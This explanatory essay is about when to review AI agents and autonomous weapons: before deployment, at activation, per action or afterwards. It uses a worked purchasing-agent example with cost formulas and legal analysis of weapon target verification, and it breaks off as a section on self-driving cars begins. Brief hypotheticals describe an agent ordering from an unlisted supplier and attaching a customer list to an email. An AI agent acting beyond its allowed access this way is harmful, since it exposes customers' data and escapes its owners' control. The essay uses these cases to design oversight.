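# When to review the safety and lawfulness of AI agents that choose their own actions

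## The possible moments of review, with a worked example

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. A person gives it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and order supplies. Trading programs that place their own orders and weapons that pick their own targets raise much the same problem, even when they contain no language model.

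A company that buys ordinary accounting software can test the procedure it will run, and that procedure will be the same next month. But a person who deploys an AI agent approves only a goal, and learns the steps later, if at all. Someone still has to judge whether the system is safe and whether its actions are lawful. They can review it before it starts, at each action while it runs, or after something has gone wrong.

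An invented example helps show the drawbacks of each choice. A firm's purchasing agent makes 200 purchases of parts and office supplies a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, for example by ordering the wrong size of bolt or ordering the same bolts twice.

### What a reviewer knows, and when

The earliest time to review the agent is while its developer is still building it. Developers train agents by letting them practise with tools, and test them in much the same way, so an unfinished purchasing agent may already have a working payment card. At this point, a reviewer can check which websites the practice environment can reach and whether an order placed in a test would go to a real supplier. The reviewer knows very little about how the agent will behave, because the practice and test runs are meant to reveal that. This review is easy to overlook because testing already looks like a form of review.

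The next stage is deployment, which means making a system available for real use, either inside the developer's organisation (internal deployment) or to outsiders (release). A reviewer just before deployment has test results, including a figure like 0.1%, but that figure covers only the orders the testers thought of. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability for AI, argues that even sophisticated risk assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once a system is in real use. That seems right, but it is a weaker objection to limits that a developer sets before deployment, because a spending limit works even on errors that nobody foresaw.

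Activation is the moment a user sets an already deployed system to work on a particular task. The user knows things that no tester could, such as when the workshop needs bolts (by Thursday), how much money is left this quarter, and which supplier was late last time, but does not know which 200 purchases the system will then make.

In per-action review, a person or software checks a single action before it takes effect. The reviewer in the worked example sees the order itself, including its supplier, quantity and price, which is more detail than any earlier review offers. But a reviewer who sees orders one at a time can miss their combined effect, and might approve five orders for the same drill, placed an hour apart, because each looks sensible on its own.

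After-the-fact review means judging an action once it has happened, by audit, penalty or lawsuit. The reviewer knows the outcome if someone kept the records, but can do nothing about that order except seek a refund.

Different rules suit different moments. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, offer a test for sorting them, and they happen to work it through on a purchasing agent of their own. Their test asks four things about a rule:

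- Can anyone observe the event before it happens, or as it happens?
- Is the rule crisp enough for a machine to apply?
- Can someone step in early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- If enforcement is imperfect, can someone reconstruct the evidence later?

A list of approved suppliers does well on the first three criteria, so software can check it before each order goes out. A rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly does badly on the second, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Koch and Wellbrock leave that rule to human judgement and periodic audit. If nobody can observe an event at the time or reconstruct it afterwards, it can only be addressed in the design of the system.

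They also describe how a sensible rule can fail even when it is assigned to the right moment. In one variant, the agent reads an out-of-date record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier that is not on the list, because nobody tied the check to the act of sending. In another, the agent waits for a manager's approval, but the log does not show who gave it, so a later auditor cannot attribute the purchase to anyone. In a third, the rule blocks every unlisted supplier and stops a legitimate emergency order. The work is a synthesis of 24 sources with no new experiment, so the test is best treated as a sorting aid.

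### Bounded outcomes and unsupervised choices

Two properties of the agent matter a good deal for which moment to choose, and people often run them together.

A bounded outcome is a result whose worst case someone has limited in advance, for example by a spending cap, a fixed area or a time limit. An unsupervised choice is one the system makes after activation that nobody checks before it takes effect. An agent that makes unsupervised choices is not necessarily dangerous, and having a person approve each step does not guarantee safety.

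Suppose the firm gives its agent a card that refuses any payment above €50, and nobody reviews the orders. In a day of 200 purchases, the agent can spend at most 200 × €50 = €10,000. Now suppose a clerk approves every order, but the agent can draw on the firm's whole credit line. The clerk's supervision doesn't cap the possible loss, because a tired clerk could miss a misplaced decimal point and approve a €400,000 order for bolts.

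The firm could have both the clerk and the card, or neither. The clerk helps only with errors that the clerk notices, while the card stops a large payment even if nobody has understood what is wrong with it. However, the card can't stop other kinds of action.

### When checking a purchase pays

At an error rate of 0.1%, each purchase has a 0.999 chance of being right. If errors strike independently, the chance that all 200 in a day are right is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, which is about 0.82. So the chance of at least one error in a day is

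1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

The chance of at least one error is about 63% over a five-day week and about 98% over a month of twenty working days. A reviewer who approves the agent before deployment should therefore expect it to make a mistake within a month, even though it is right 99.9% of the time.

Whether anyone should check each purchase is a separate matter, since it depends on what an error costs. Call the error rate ε, the loss from one error L, the cost of one check c, and the share of errors that the reviewer catches d. Without a check, the firm expects to lose εL on each purchase. With a check it pays c for certain and still loses money on the errors that slip past, which comes to c + ε(1 − d)L. Checking is cheaper when

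c + ε(1 − d)L < εL,

and that simplifies to

ε × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes half a minute of a clerk's time at €30 an hour, so c = €0.25, and the clerk catches every error, so d = 1. Checking then pays only if an error costs more than €0.25 ÷ 0.001 = €250. With the €50 cap in place, checking costs the firm five times what it saves. Without the cap, an error might mean ordering a pallet of bolts instead of a box, at a cost of €20,000, which is far above the €250 threshold.

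| Loss per error | Expected saving per check | Cost per check | Expected saving per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 (the cap) | €0.05 | €0.25 | €10 | €50 |
| €250 (break-even) | €0.25 | €0.25 | €50 | €50 |
| €20,000 (no cap) | €20 | €0.25 | €4,000 | €50 |

The agent is the same in every row and errs just as often. Only the size of the worst case has changed.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a slightly more general version of the purchasing rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review has the lower expected loss exactly when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the machine is right and r is the chance that an error remains after review. Substituting q = 1 − ε and r = ε(1 − d) gives the purchasing rule. The general form is useful because r can also include errors that the reviewer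 introduces. A clerk who wrongly "corrects" one good order in a thousand creates about as many errors as the agent did, so even a free check achieves nothing. Lonkar reports no data on real reviewers. The value of ε must also be estimated from evidence, and a test with no errors does not prove that it is zero. By the approximation Lonkar gives, 3,000 flawless trial purchases would show only that ε is probably below 0.1%.

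If every purchase had the same ε and the same L, the rule would be to check all of them or none. Factories reached this conclusion about incoming parts long before AI agents existed. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes it as the "all-or-none rule" of W. Edwards Deming, the quality-control theorist, which holds under certain conditions. Real orders differ in size, though, so the firm can do better by checking only the large ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar escalation rule, in which the agent asks a person when its chance of success looks too low, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds a limit on what it may spend alone. If an error can lose the full price of an order, the purchasing formula suggests setting that limit at €250. If five orders a day exceed it, the clerk's checks cost €1.25 a day.

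In practice, d and c vary. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up, so a system that asks too often makes its own review less effective. If the clerk's catch rate drops to a half, the break-even loss doubles to €500. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes an easily overlooked part of c, the delay to everything else waiting for the same reviewer. A firm can at least measure d by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends a limit on each reviewer's load.

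### Where the rule fails

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one agent share their faults. If 1,000 firms use the same purchasing agent, each with the €50 cap, and errors are independent, about 200 of the day's 200,000 purchases go wrong and the firms together lose up to €10,000. If the errors instead have one cause, such as a price format that the model misreads, every purchase at every firm might be wrong on one day in a thousand. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but on the bad day the firms lose up to €10 million and suppliers face 1,000 customers returning goods at once.

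Shared errors also change the value of checking. If a fault spoils either all of the day's orders or none of them, a clerk who checks the first order each morning can stop the other 199. That check costs €0.25 and has an expected saving of 0.001 × €10,000 = €10. Checking every capped purchase is therefore still wasteful, but checking one a day has an expected saving of forty times its cost. Lonkar mentions that the simple model may need to account for correlated errors. Such errors can also lower d. If the firm replaces the clerk with checking software built on the same model, the checker may misread the same price format, and its catch rate could fall to zero on the day the fault occurs.

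One error can also cause another. If the agent orders the wrong bolts and the stock system records them as the right ones, tomorrow's order starts from a false count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls a failure that spreads from one layer of a system to the next a cross-layer cascade. The €50 cap limits the first purchase, but L in the formula should also include everything that follows from it.

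Money does not measure every harm. For example, the agent buys the wrong respirator filter for €12, well under any cap, and a worker breathes in solvent. An economist can put a price on the injury and still use the formula, but the answer then depends almost entirely on that price, and a refund would not undo the injury. The formula doesn't suit questions of lawfulness either. If the law forbids trade with a supplier, a €5 order breaks it just as a €5,000 order does.

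Finally, a spending cap limits only what the agent can spend. Suppose the agent emails a supplier to ask for a quote and attaches the firm's customer list. It has spent nothing, but the harm may be greater than any it could have done with the card. Limiting that harm requires bounds on which files the agent can open and whom it can write to. Koch and Wellbrock put limits on access partly in the design of the system and partly in checks while it runs. For a reviewer, a description of an agent as "bounded" is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of harm being limited.

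### Rules before harm, or liability after it

The formula also depends on whose losses L includes. A firm deciding whether to pay for a clerk counts its own losses. If the agent leaks a customer's address, the customer bears the loss, and the firm counts it only if the law makes the firm pay.

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, set out the standard comparison of the two ways to make it care. The *Journal of Legal Studies* published the article in 1984. Under liability, a victim sues after the harm. Under regulation, a public authority imposes safety requirements beforehand. Shavell names four factors that decide which works better:

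- **Who knows the risk.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which is an advantage when the firm understands its own risks better than an authority does.
- **Ability to pay.** A firm that could not pay for the harm in full has too little reason to prevent it.
- **The chance of escaping suit.** A firm that expects no lawsuit has too little reason as well.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise firms that would never have hurt anyone.

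Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the middle two into a formula. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, and h the harm. It is best for society if the firm minimises x + p(x)h. But a firm with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, will minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), as though the harm were only q times the smaller of h and y.

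The same substitution works in the purchasing rule. Suppose a leaked address does €2,000 of harm, and one victim in ten traces the leak and sues. At a leak rate of 0.1%, a €0.25 check that catches every leak prevents €2 of expected harm. But the firm's L is only €200, below its break-even of €250, so it correctly calculates that checking would lose it money and does not check, which is bad for everyone else.

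Writers on AI have found both weaknesses in practice. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that many AI legal services come from early-stage companies with limited funds, and that a client needs costly experts to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which deals with the most advanced AI models, notes that large firms too can lack the assets to compensate their victims. One remedy is insurance, which has to be compulsory because a firm gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay. Administrative cost is harder to judge because lawsuits, though they may be rare, are expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that only about half of the money from American injury suits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the public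 scheme for vaccine injuries.

The argument for rules in advance is most open to challenge over what the regulator knows about the risk. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects the arguments in favour, including the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's point that people may be unable to control an AI system once it exists, but this makes it no harder to direct its development beforehand. That is true, but a regulator still has to know what to require. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how risky each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe firms then take too many precautions and dangerous ones too few. A law requiring human approval of every purchase by an AI agent would have this defect, since it would demand the same checks from the firm with the €50 cap as from the firm with an open credit line. Shavell also considers the reverse case, in which the regulator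 knows something about the risk that the firms do not, as an authority would if it had seen the same pricing fault at fifty companies.

He concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best. Liability alone would be enough if every victim would sue and every firm could pay, but it adds nothing to regulation when hardly anyone would sue or pay. In between, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the riskier firms to exceed it. For purchasing agents, that minimum standard could plausibly be a spending cap. A cap costs little to impose and can keep the financial harm from bad orders within what the firm could pay, which removes one of the two reasons liability fails. It doesn't address the other reason, that victims may not sue, and this remains a problem for leaked data because victims struggle to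 trace the harm.

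## Whether an autonomous weapon's attacks can be judged lawful at activation

Nobody can undo a missile strike, so the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) places many of its duties on people while they are planning an attack. Those duties are hard to apply to an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated, because the person who activates it knows what kind of target it will strike, but not which one, or exactly when and where.

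Some autonomous weapons have been in use for decades. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980 and can find, track and shoot at a target with no input from its operator. Firing at missiles over the open sea raises few legal problems because there are usually few civilians nearby. But Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, expects better sensors and machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

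### Review of the weapon type

The earliest legal check takes place when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its armed forces conduct their own legal reviews, and the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 adds a policy review for autonomous weapons. The directive's 2023 version requires senior officials to approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming fire.

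Reviews of this kind can establish whether a weapon can be used lawfully at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, explains the test in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. Under this test, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful everywhere, if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A reviewer can check for this by testing the weapon's sensors, target-recognition software and strike accuracy.

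Test results apply only to the weapon as it was when tested. If an engineer later updates the software, the weapon may recognise different vehicles or make different mistakes, which is a good reason to review it again. A weapon that keeps learning in use is a harder case, because it could change between the latest test and the strike. The ICRC thinks that a learning weapon whose effects a commander could not reasonably anticipate would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

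A weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully. Suppose its software recognises a type of enemy troop carrier. If the user activates it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike, the ICRC would call that an indiscriminate attack, however well the weapon did in testing. Someone therefore has to judge the use as well as the weapon, and lawyers disagree about when that is possible.

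### The Red Cross position

The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine, because a state can obey the law only through the people who act for it, and some of the rules are expressly addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software may carry out technical tasks, but in the ICRC's view, deciding whether an object is a military objective takes human judgement about the particular context.

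By definition, no human intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, so if a human must judge the attack, they must do so by then. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that others date the attack differently. It finds some support for this view in the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

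The user cannot know at activation which objects the weapon will meet. So the user must assess every strike that anything could trigger, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active, and allow for foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The user can do this only if there are few possibilities, so the ICRC proposes limits on targets, area, duration and situation.

An invented example shows how the limits work. A weapon hunts for mobile rocket launchers, and its software mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. In each square kilometre, three civilian lorries an hour come into its view. The expected number of wrong matches is

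lorries per km² per hour × area × hours × error rate.

If a weapon scans three lorries per km² per hour and wrongly matches one in 1,000, a half-hour search of 4 km² covers six lorries and has about a 0.6% chance of a wrong match. A five-hour search of 100 km² covers 1,500 lorries and should produce about 1.5 wrong matches. The chance of at least one is then 78%, assuming that the errors are independent.

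The limits on area and duration reduce two of these numbers directly. The limit on situation would confine the weapon to places without civilians or civilian objects, so the number of lorries would be zero. The limit on targets reduces the error rate, because some military objects are much easier than others to distinguish from civilian ones. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that recognises the signature of a military submarine with one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but fleeing civilians might be driving the kind of truck that triggers the second.

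These limits confine any harm to a fixed place and period. They are a looser bound than a spending cap, because a single wrong strike inside even a very small area could still hit a bus.

Another reason to limit targets, which the arithmetic leaves out, is that an object's legal status can change after the weapon is activated. In law, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object can meet the first condition by its nature, as a tank does, or by its location, purpose or use. A civilian vehicle meets it by use while carrying soldiers to the front. A weapon could identify the vehicle correctly and still strike it an hour after the soldiers got out. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature,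 since their legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike.

A person's status can change within seconds. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected, but their movements can look much like those of a soldier preparing to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states regard it as a surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would also ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, since nobody could assess their possible strikes in advance.

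Much of this is close to what armed forces already do. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and with an operator who can intervene in almost all cases. The ICRC also proposes effective human supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon in time. These proposals are sensible, but they don't fit well with the claim that the legal assessment can only be made before activation. A supervisor who cancels a strike because a bus has appeared is making a legal judgement about that strike after activation.

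### Why Sari thinks activation is too early

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol contains the duty of target verification. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that what they are about to attack is a military objective, and that no other rule of the Protocol protects it. Sari divides this duty into four parts:

- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
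- assessing how reliable that information is
- legal characterisation, which means judging whether the target is a military objective
- confirming that the individual person or object about to be struck is the one that the information and the legal judgement concern

The article expressly mentions only legal characterisation. Sari derives the other parts from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military manuals.

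Sari's argument depends mainly on the need to confirm the individual target. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The article refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and Sari finds similar wording in drafts going back to 1958. He also cites the war crimes case of Dragomir Milošević, in which the defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges rejected this argument and required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants.

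Military practice also requires checks after a target has been approved. NATO staff can spend weeks building a file on a target, checking the intelligence and obtaining legal approval. The crew that carries out the attack must still make a "positive identification" immediately beforehand, to confirm that what they see is the approved target. Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that the duty to verify a target continues after it is put on an approved list.

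When a user activates an autonomous weapon, they have only a description of a target, such as "hostile radar", and an area where something may fit it. Sari concludes that the user cannot finish verifying the target at activation, however carefully they chose the area. The duty to verify cannot be fulfilled until the weapon has selected an object, and at that point only the weapon is there to confirm the target.

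This applies to a fairly specific group of weapons. If an operator has already chosen the individual target, as with a missile fired at a known building, the weapon doesn't select a target, so it isn't autonomous in the relevant sense. At the other extreme, Sari thinks it is unrealistic at present to expect a deployed weapon to find, develop and legally approve its own targets all by itself. A United Nations panel said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, had a "fire, forget and find" capability in Libya in 2020. Sari points out that even if the panel was right, its account doesn't show that the drone carried out all of those steps on board.

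The court cases are limited evidence because they concerned people firing conventional weapons. They show that a commander cannot excuse an attack by describing the neighbourhood, but the courts did not decide whether a commander may rely on a description so narrow that almost everything that fits it is a lawful target.

### Two configurations

Sari tests the argument on two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target. It searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives onto a match. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack. Its users can launch it without knowing where any radar is.

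The SPICE-250 is a guided munition with a camera and software that recognises targets. In standard use, the operator selects a type of target and assigns a particular target to each weapon, which leaves little for the weapon to select. Its manufacturer, Rafael, has described the automatic choice of a secondary target as a possible future addition. Sari deliberately goes further and assumes that a weapon of this kind searches an area for several categories of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, whose positions nobody knows at launch. It then ranks what it finds and chooses among them. His conclusions are therefore about this assumed configuration, not about how the SPICE-250 is used today.

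| Part of verification | Harpy | Extended SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of radar signatures. The weapon senses emissions in its area. | People approve the target profiles. The weapon searches the area and detects candidates. |
| Assessing reliability | People set the confidence a match must reach. The weapon compares each emission with the library. | People set the confidence a match must reach. The weapon compares each object with features it has learned. |
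| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. | People decide before launch which categories are lawful targets. |
| Confirming the individual target | The weapon matches an emission and strikes. | The weapon classifies an object, tracks it and confirms the match before striking. |

In both configurations, people make the legal judgement about a category of target, and the weapon confirms that an individual object belongs to it. The Harpy's task is fairly simple because it recognises its target by the feature that defines the category. An object that emits the signal of a hostile air-defence radar is very probably a hostile air-defence radar. The Harpy also strikes as soon as it has a match, so it doesn't have to keep track of which object it identified.

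The extended SPICE-250 relies on visual features as evidence of the legally relevant ones. A long vehicle with a tube on top, for example, may be an artillery piece, but it may be something else. The weapon also has to follow the chosen vehicle until impact without confusing it with another. Sari concedes that if the weapon can adjust its own target profiles or confidence thresholds as it learns, the distinction between applying a person's legal judgement and making a new one becomes less clear.

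The required confidence also depends on where the weapon is. If the invented launcher-hunter recognises every launcher it meets, then in the small area, with one launcher present, it should match that launcher and only 0.006 lorries, so less than 1% of its matches are wrong. In the large area, with five launchers present, it should match all five and 1.5 lorries, so about 23% of its matches are wrong. The software is the same in both places and could report the same confidence each time. A user who sets the threshold therefore needs to know roughly how much civilian traffic to expect. This is a reason to keep a serious review at activation, even if Sari is right that it cannot be the last one.

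Sari's division of labour also depends on the choice of target. An object is a military objective only if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Sari cites the jurist Frits Kalshoven's point that this requirement prevents commanders from relying exclusively on abstract categories. Yet an operator who approves "hostile radars" before launch is relying on a category. This seems acceptable for an active air-defence radar, because destroying it will nearly always help the attacker, but it would not be acceptable for bridges or lorries. The Harpy example works partly because its targets are military by nature, and the ICRC wants all autonomous weapons restricted to such targets.

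### Proportionality, and three ways to deal with it

A strike can be unlawful even if the weapon identifies its target correctly. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule might therefore forbid a strike on a radar beside a block of flats but allow one on an identical radar that stands alone on a hill.

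Sari argues that nobody can assess either side of this comparison without knowing the actual target and its surroundings. He adds that the rule applies only to an attack on a specific military objective, so it cannot apply before the weapon has selected one. The same goes for two related duties: to choose means and methods of attack that minimise civilian harm and, where several targets would bring a similar advantage, to attack the one that endangers civilians least.

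The ICRC sees the same gap in the user's knowledge and regards it as a reason to restrict the weapon. The proportionality rule concerns expected harm, so applying it always requires a forecast. If a weapon searches an empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes, a commander can reasonably expect no civilian harm from any strike it might make. Learning which ship it had chosen would add very little to that forecast. Sari's point about timing seems correct on his reading of the rule, but it has little practical effect in this case.

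Averaging the expected deaths across all possible strikes can make an unlawful attack appear lawful. Suppose the weapon might find any one of ten identical radars, nine of them on empty hillsides and one beside a block of flats with 100 people inside. If each is equally likely and a strike on the last would kill everyone in the flats, the expected number of deaths is ten. A commander might decide that ten deaths would not be excessive, even though any actual strike would kill either no one or 100 people. The ICRC avoids this error by requiring every possible strike to be lawful, so the user could not activate the weapon unless the strike beside the flats was lawful too.

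Sari offers three ways to make the assessment after activation, and he acknowledges drawbacks in all of them.

The weapon could send what its sensors detect to a human operator, who would judge the likely civilian harm before the strike. This per-action review would probably be the most reliable remedy when a radar stands beside a block of flats. But it needs a working connection, and it slows the attack, which removes much of the reason for using an autonomous weapon. If the operator chooses the individual target, the weapon may no longer count as autonomous for that strike.

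The weapon could instead assess proportionality itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that current AI lacks the sophistication for the contextual and value-based judgements it requires. A program could estimate how many people are in a building. But it would also need to decide how many deaths destroying a radar would justify, and commanders have no agreed figure to give it.

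The weapon could also be programmed to disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This avoids the comparison and makes the software's task much simpler. Sari objects that it severely limits the weapon's usefulness, since an enemy near any civilians would be safe from it. He also thinks it would be harder to avoid all risk to civilian property than all risk to civilians. The weapon must also be able to detect such a risk. A weapon that senses only radar emissions cannot detect the block of flats, so it would need other sensors or a map of places to avoid.

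Disengagement, Sari's remedy, is similar to the ICRC's limit on situation. The ICRC's proposal has a person choose a place without civilians beforehand, while disengagement has the weapon check for civilians just before it strikes. A cautious commander could use both, since the check might detect a civilian bus that arrived after activation.

### Is there a dilemma?

Sari argues that if people must make every legal assessment before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because one part of target verification cannot be done that early. The ICRC and most states do not believe that all autonomous weapons are unlawful. If those who hold the ICRC's view want to allow any of these weapons, Sari concludes, they must accept that a machine may make some legal assessments.

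Some lawyers accept the first option. In a 2016 chapter cited by Sari and subtitled "Why Autonomous Weapons Systems are Unlawful", Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to exercise discretion, which an automated system cannot do. Their position is consistent and avoids having to decide which legal tasks are simple enough to hand over. But if it applied without exceptions, it would presumably also forbid a Phalanx from shooting down a missile over open sea. That ban is hard to justify as a protection for civilians when none are nearby.

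Others accept that targeting steps can be delegated to software. According to Sari, Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a person rather than software complete them. William Boothby considers the article "agnostic" about whether a person takes the precautions. Sari agrees, and answers the objection that only a person can "doubt" whether a target is civilian, as other articles of the Protocol require in uncertain cases. He says a weapon that holds fire when its confidence is too low has the effect the rule requires.

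That answer is only partly convincing, because the software's confidence concerns whether an object matches a profile. An air-defence radar is almost always a lawful target, so a confidence threshold is a reasonable substitute for doubt about its legal status. But the software may identify a certain model of truck with 99% confidence and have no information about whether the people inside are soldiers or refugees.

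Boothby is also more cautious than the word "agnostic" suggests. He thinks it unlikely that autonomous attack decisions could comply with the targeting rules in the foreseeable future, except in unusual battle spaces without civilians. So although he rejects the ICRC's premise about who may judge, his conclusion about where armed forces could use the weapons is close to the ICRC's.

There may also be a middle option, in which a commander decides in advance that anything in a given area that emits a given signal before four o'clock is a lawful target. The commander has then made the legal assessment, and the weapon only detects whether a particular object emits the signal. Marco Sassòli, whom Sari also cites, similarly holds that the rules are addressed to people, but that those planning an attack may be far from it in time and place if they define its parameters and ensure that the machine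 has the information to apply them.

Sari would reply that matching an object to a profile is already part of verification and mixes questions of fact and law. He is right that the ICRC needs to explain more clearly what counts as a merely technical task. But on the conditional view, the weapon decides no open legal question, provided that the commander's general judgement holds for everything in the area. This is more likely if the area is small, the period is short and the targets are military by nature. The ICRC could therefore drop its broad claim about delegation and keep almost all of its limits.

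Another possible reply is that the law requires only feasible precautions. The drafters of Article 57 rejected an absolute duty to ensure that targets are military objectives. Many states define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. If nobody can confirm an individual target at activation, perhaps the duty doesn't require it, and a user who has done everything possible by then has complied. On this reading, autonomous weapons are not automatically unlawful, and the machine need not take over any legal duty.

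The reply works well for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile. It is weaker for a weapon that could circle for two hours with a working video link, because human confirmation is then impossible only because the commander chose not to use the link. Sari accepts that if people can feasibly verify a target with higher confidence than the machine, the duty calls for their involvement, other things being equal. Boothby thinks that if a crewed mission could meet the duty and an autonomous one could not, the commander should send the crewed mission. Sari adds that a delay could make the attacker lose the whole military advantage, and that the law may then allow a sufficiently capable machine to carry out all four parts of verification.

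A separate rule also forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, regardless of what was feasible. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC maintains, no specific objective exists yet, so the ICRC has to rely on the user having ensured that anything that can trigger a strike will be a military objective. If the attack begins only when the weapon selects an object, as Sari's account suggests, there is a specific objective, but only the machine has confirmed it. Sari seems to have the better account of when verification ends, but the ICRC's limits are still needed because they largely determine whether the machine's confirmation can be trusted.

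### What states have agreed

A treaty could settle this question. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts works from a draft that its chair revises between sessions. Sari analyses the version of 5 June 2026.

The June draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon can meet this definition even if people wrote its target profile, but not if the people responsible for the attack choose the particular target or group of targets it will strike. Sari's argument also depends on who chooses the individual target.

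The draft is less clear about who must make the legal judgement. It calls for a level of human judgement and control appropriate to the context, and does not require constant direct control. The measures it lists include "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a person must make the assessment, as the ICRC believes, or that a person must answer for an assessment that a machine has partly carried out, as Sari would allow. The draft states that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, but both sides agree on that. It does not list which verification tasks a machine may perform.

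The experts later reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). That question passed to the convention's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries also proposed negotiations.

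Nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules on autonomous weapons, while arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The UN conference ended on Saturday 21 November with only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference president said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

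The outcome still goes further than that of the previous Review Conference, in December 2021. News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported that states only allowed the expert group to continue then, with no concrete goal. The group now has to produce an instrument by a set date. But the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block the result. An ambiguous phrase about human assessment could plausibly survive until 2028 because both sides can sign it. In the meantime, the existing duty of target verification applies, and each state decides how much of that duty its commanders must complete before they activate the weapon.

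## Approval of self-driving vehicles before road use, and penalties for single driving acts

Lawyers disagree about when the legal judgement on an autonomous weapon can be made. Road law assesses self-driving vehicles at two stages. An authority approves the driving system before it goes into service, and police or regulators can then take action over individual things a car does in traffic. Nobody reviews each manoeuvre in advance, because the car makes too many.

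### Britain's self-driving test

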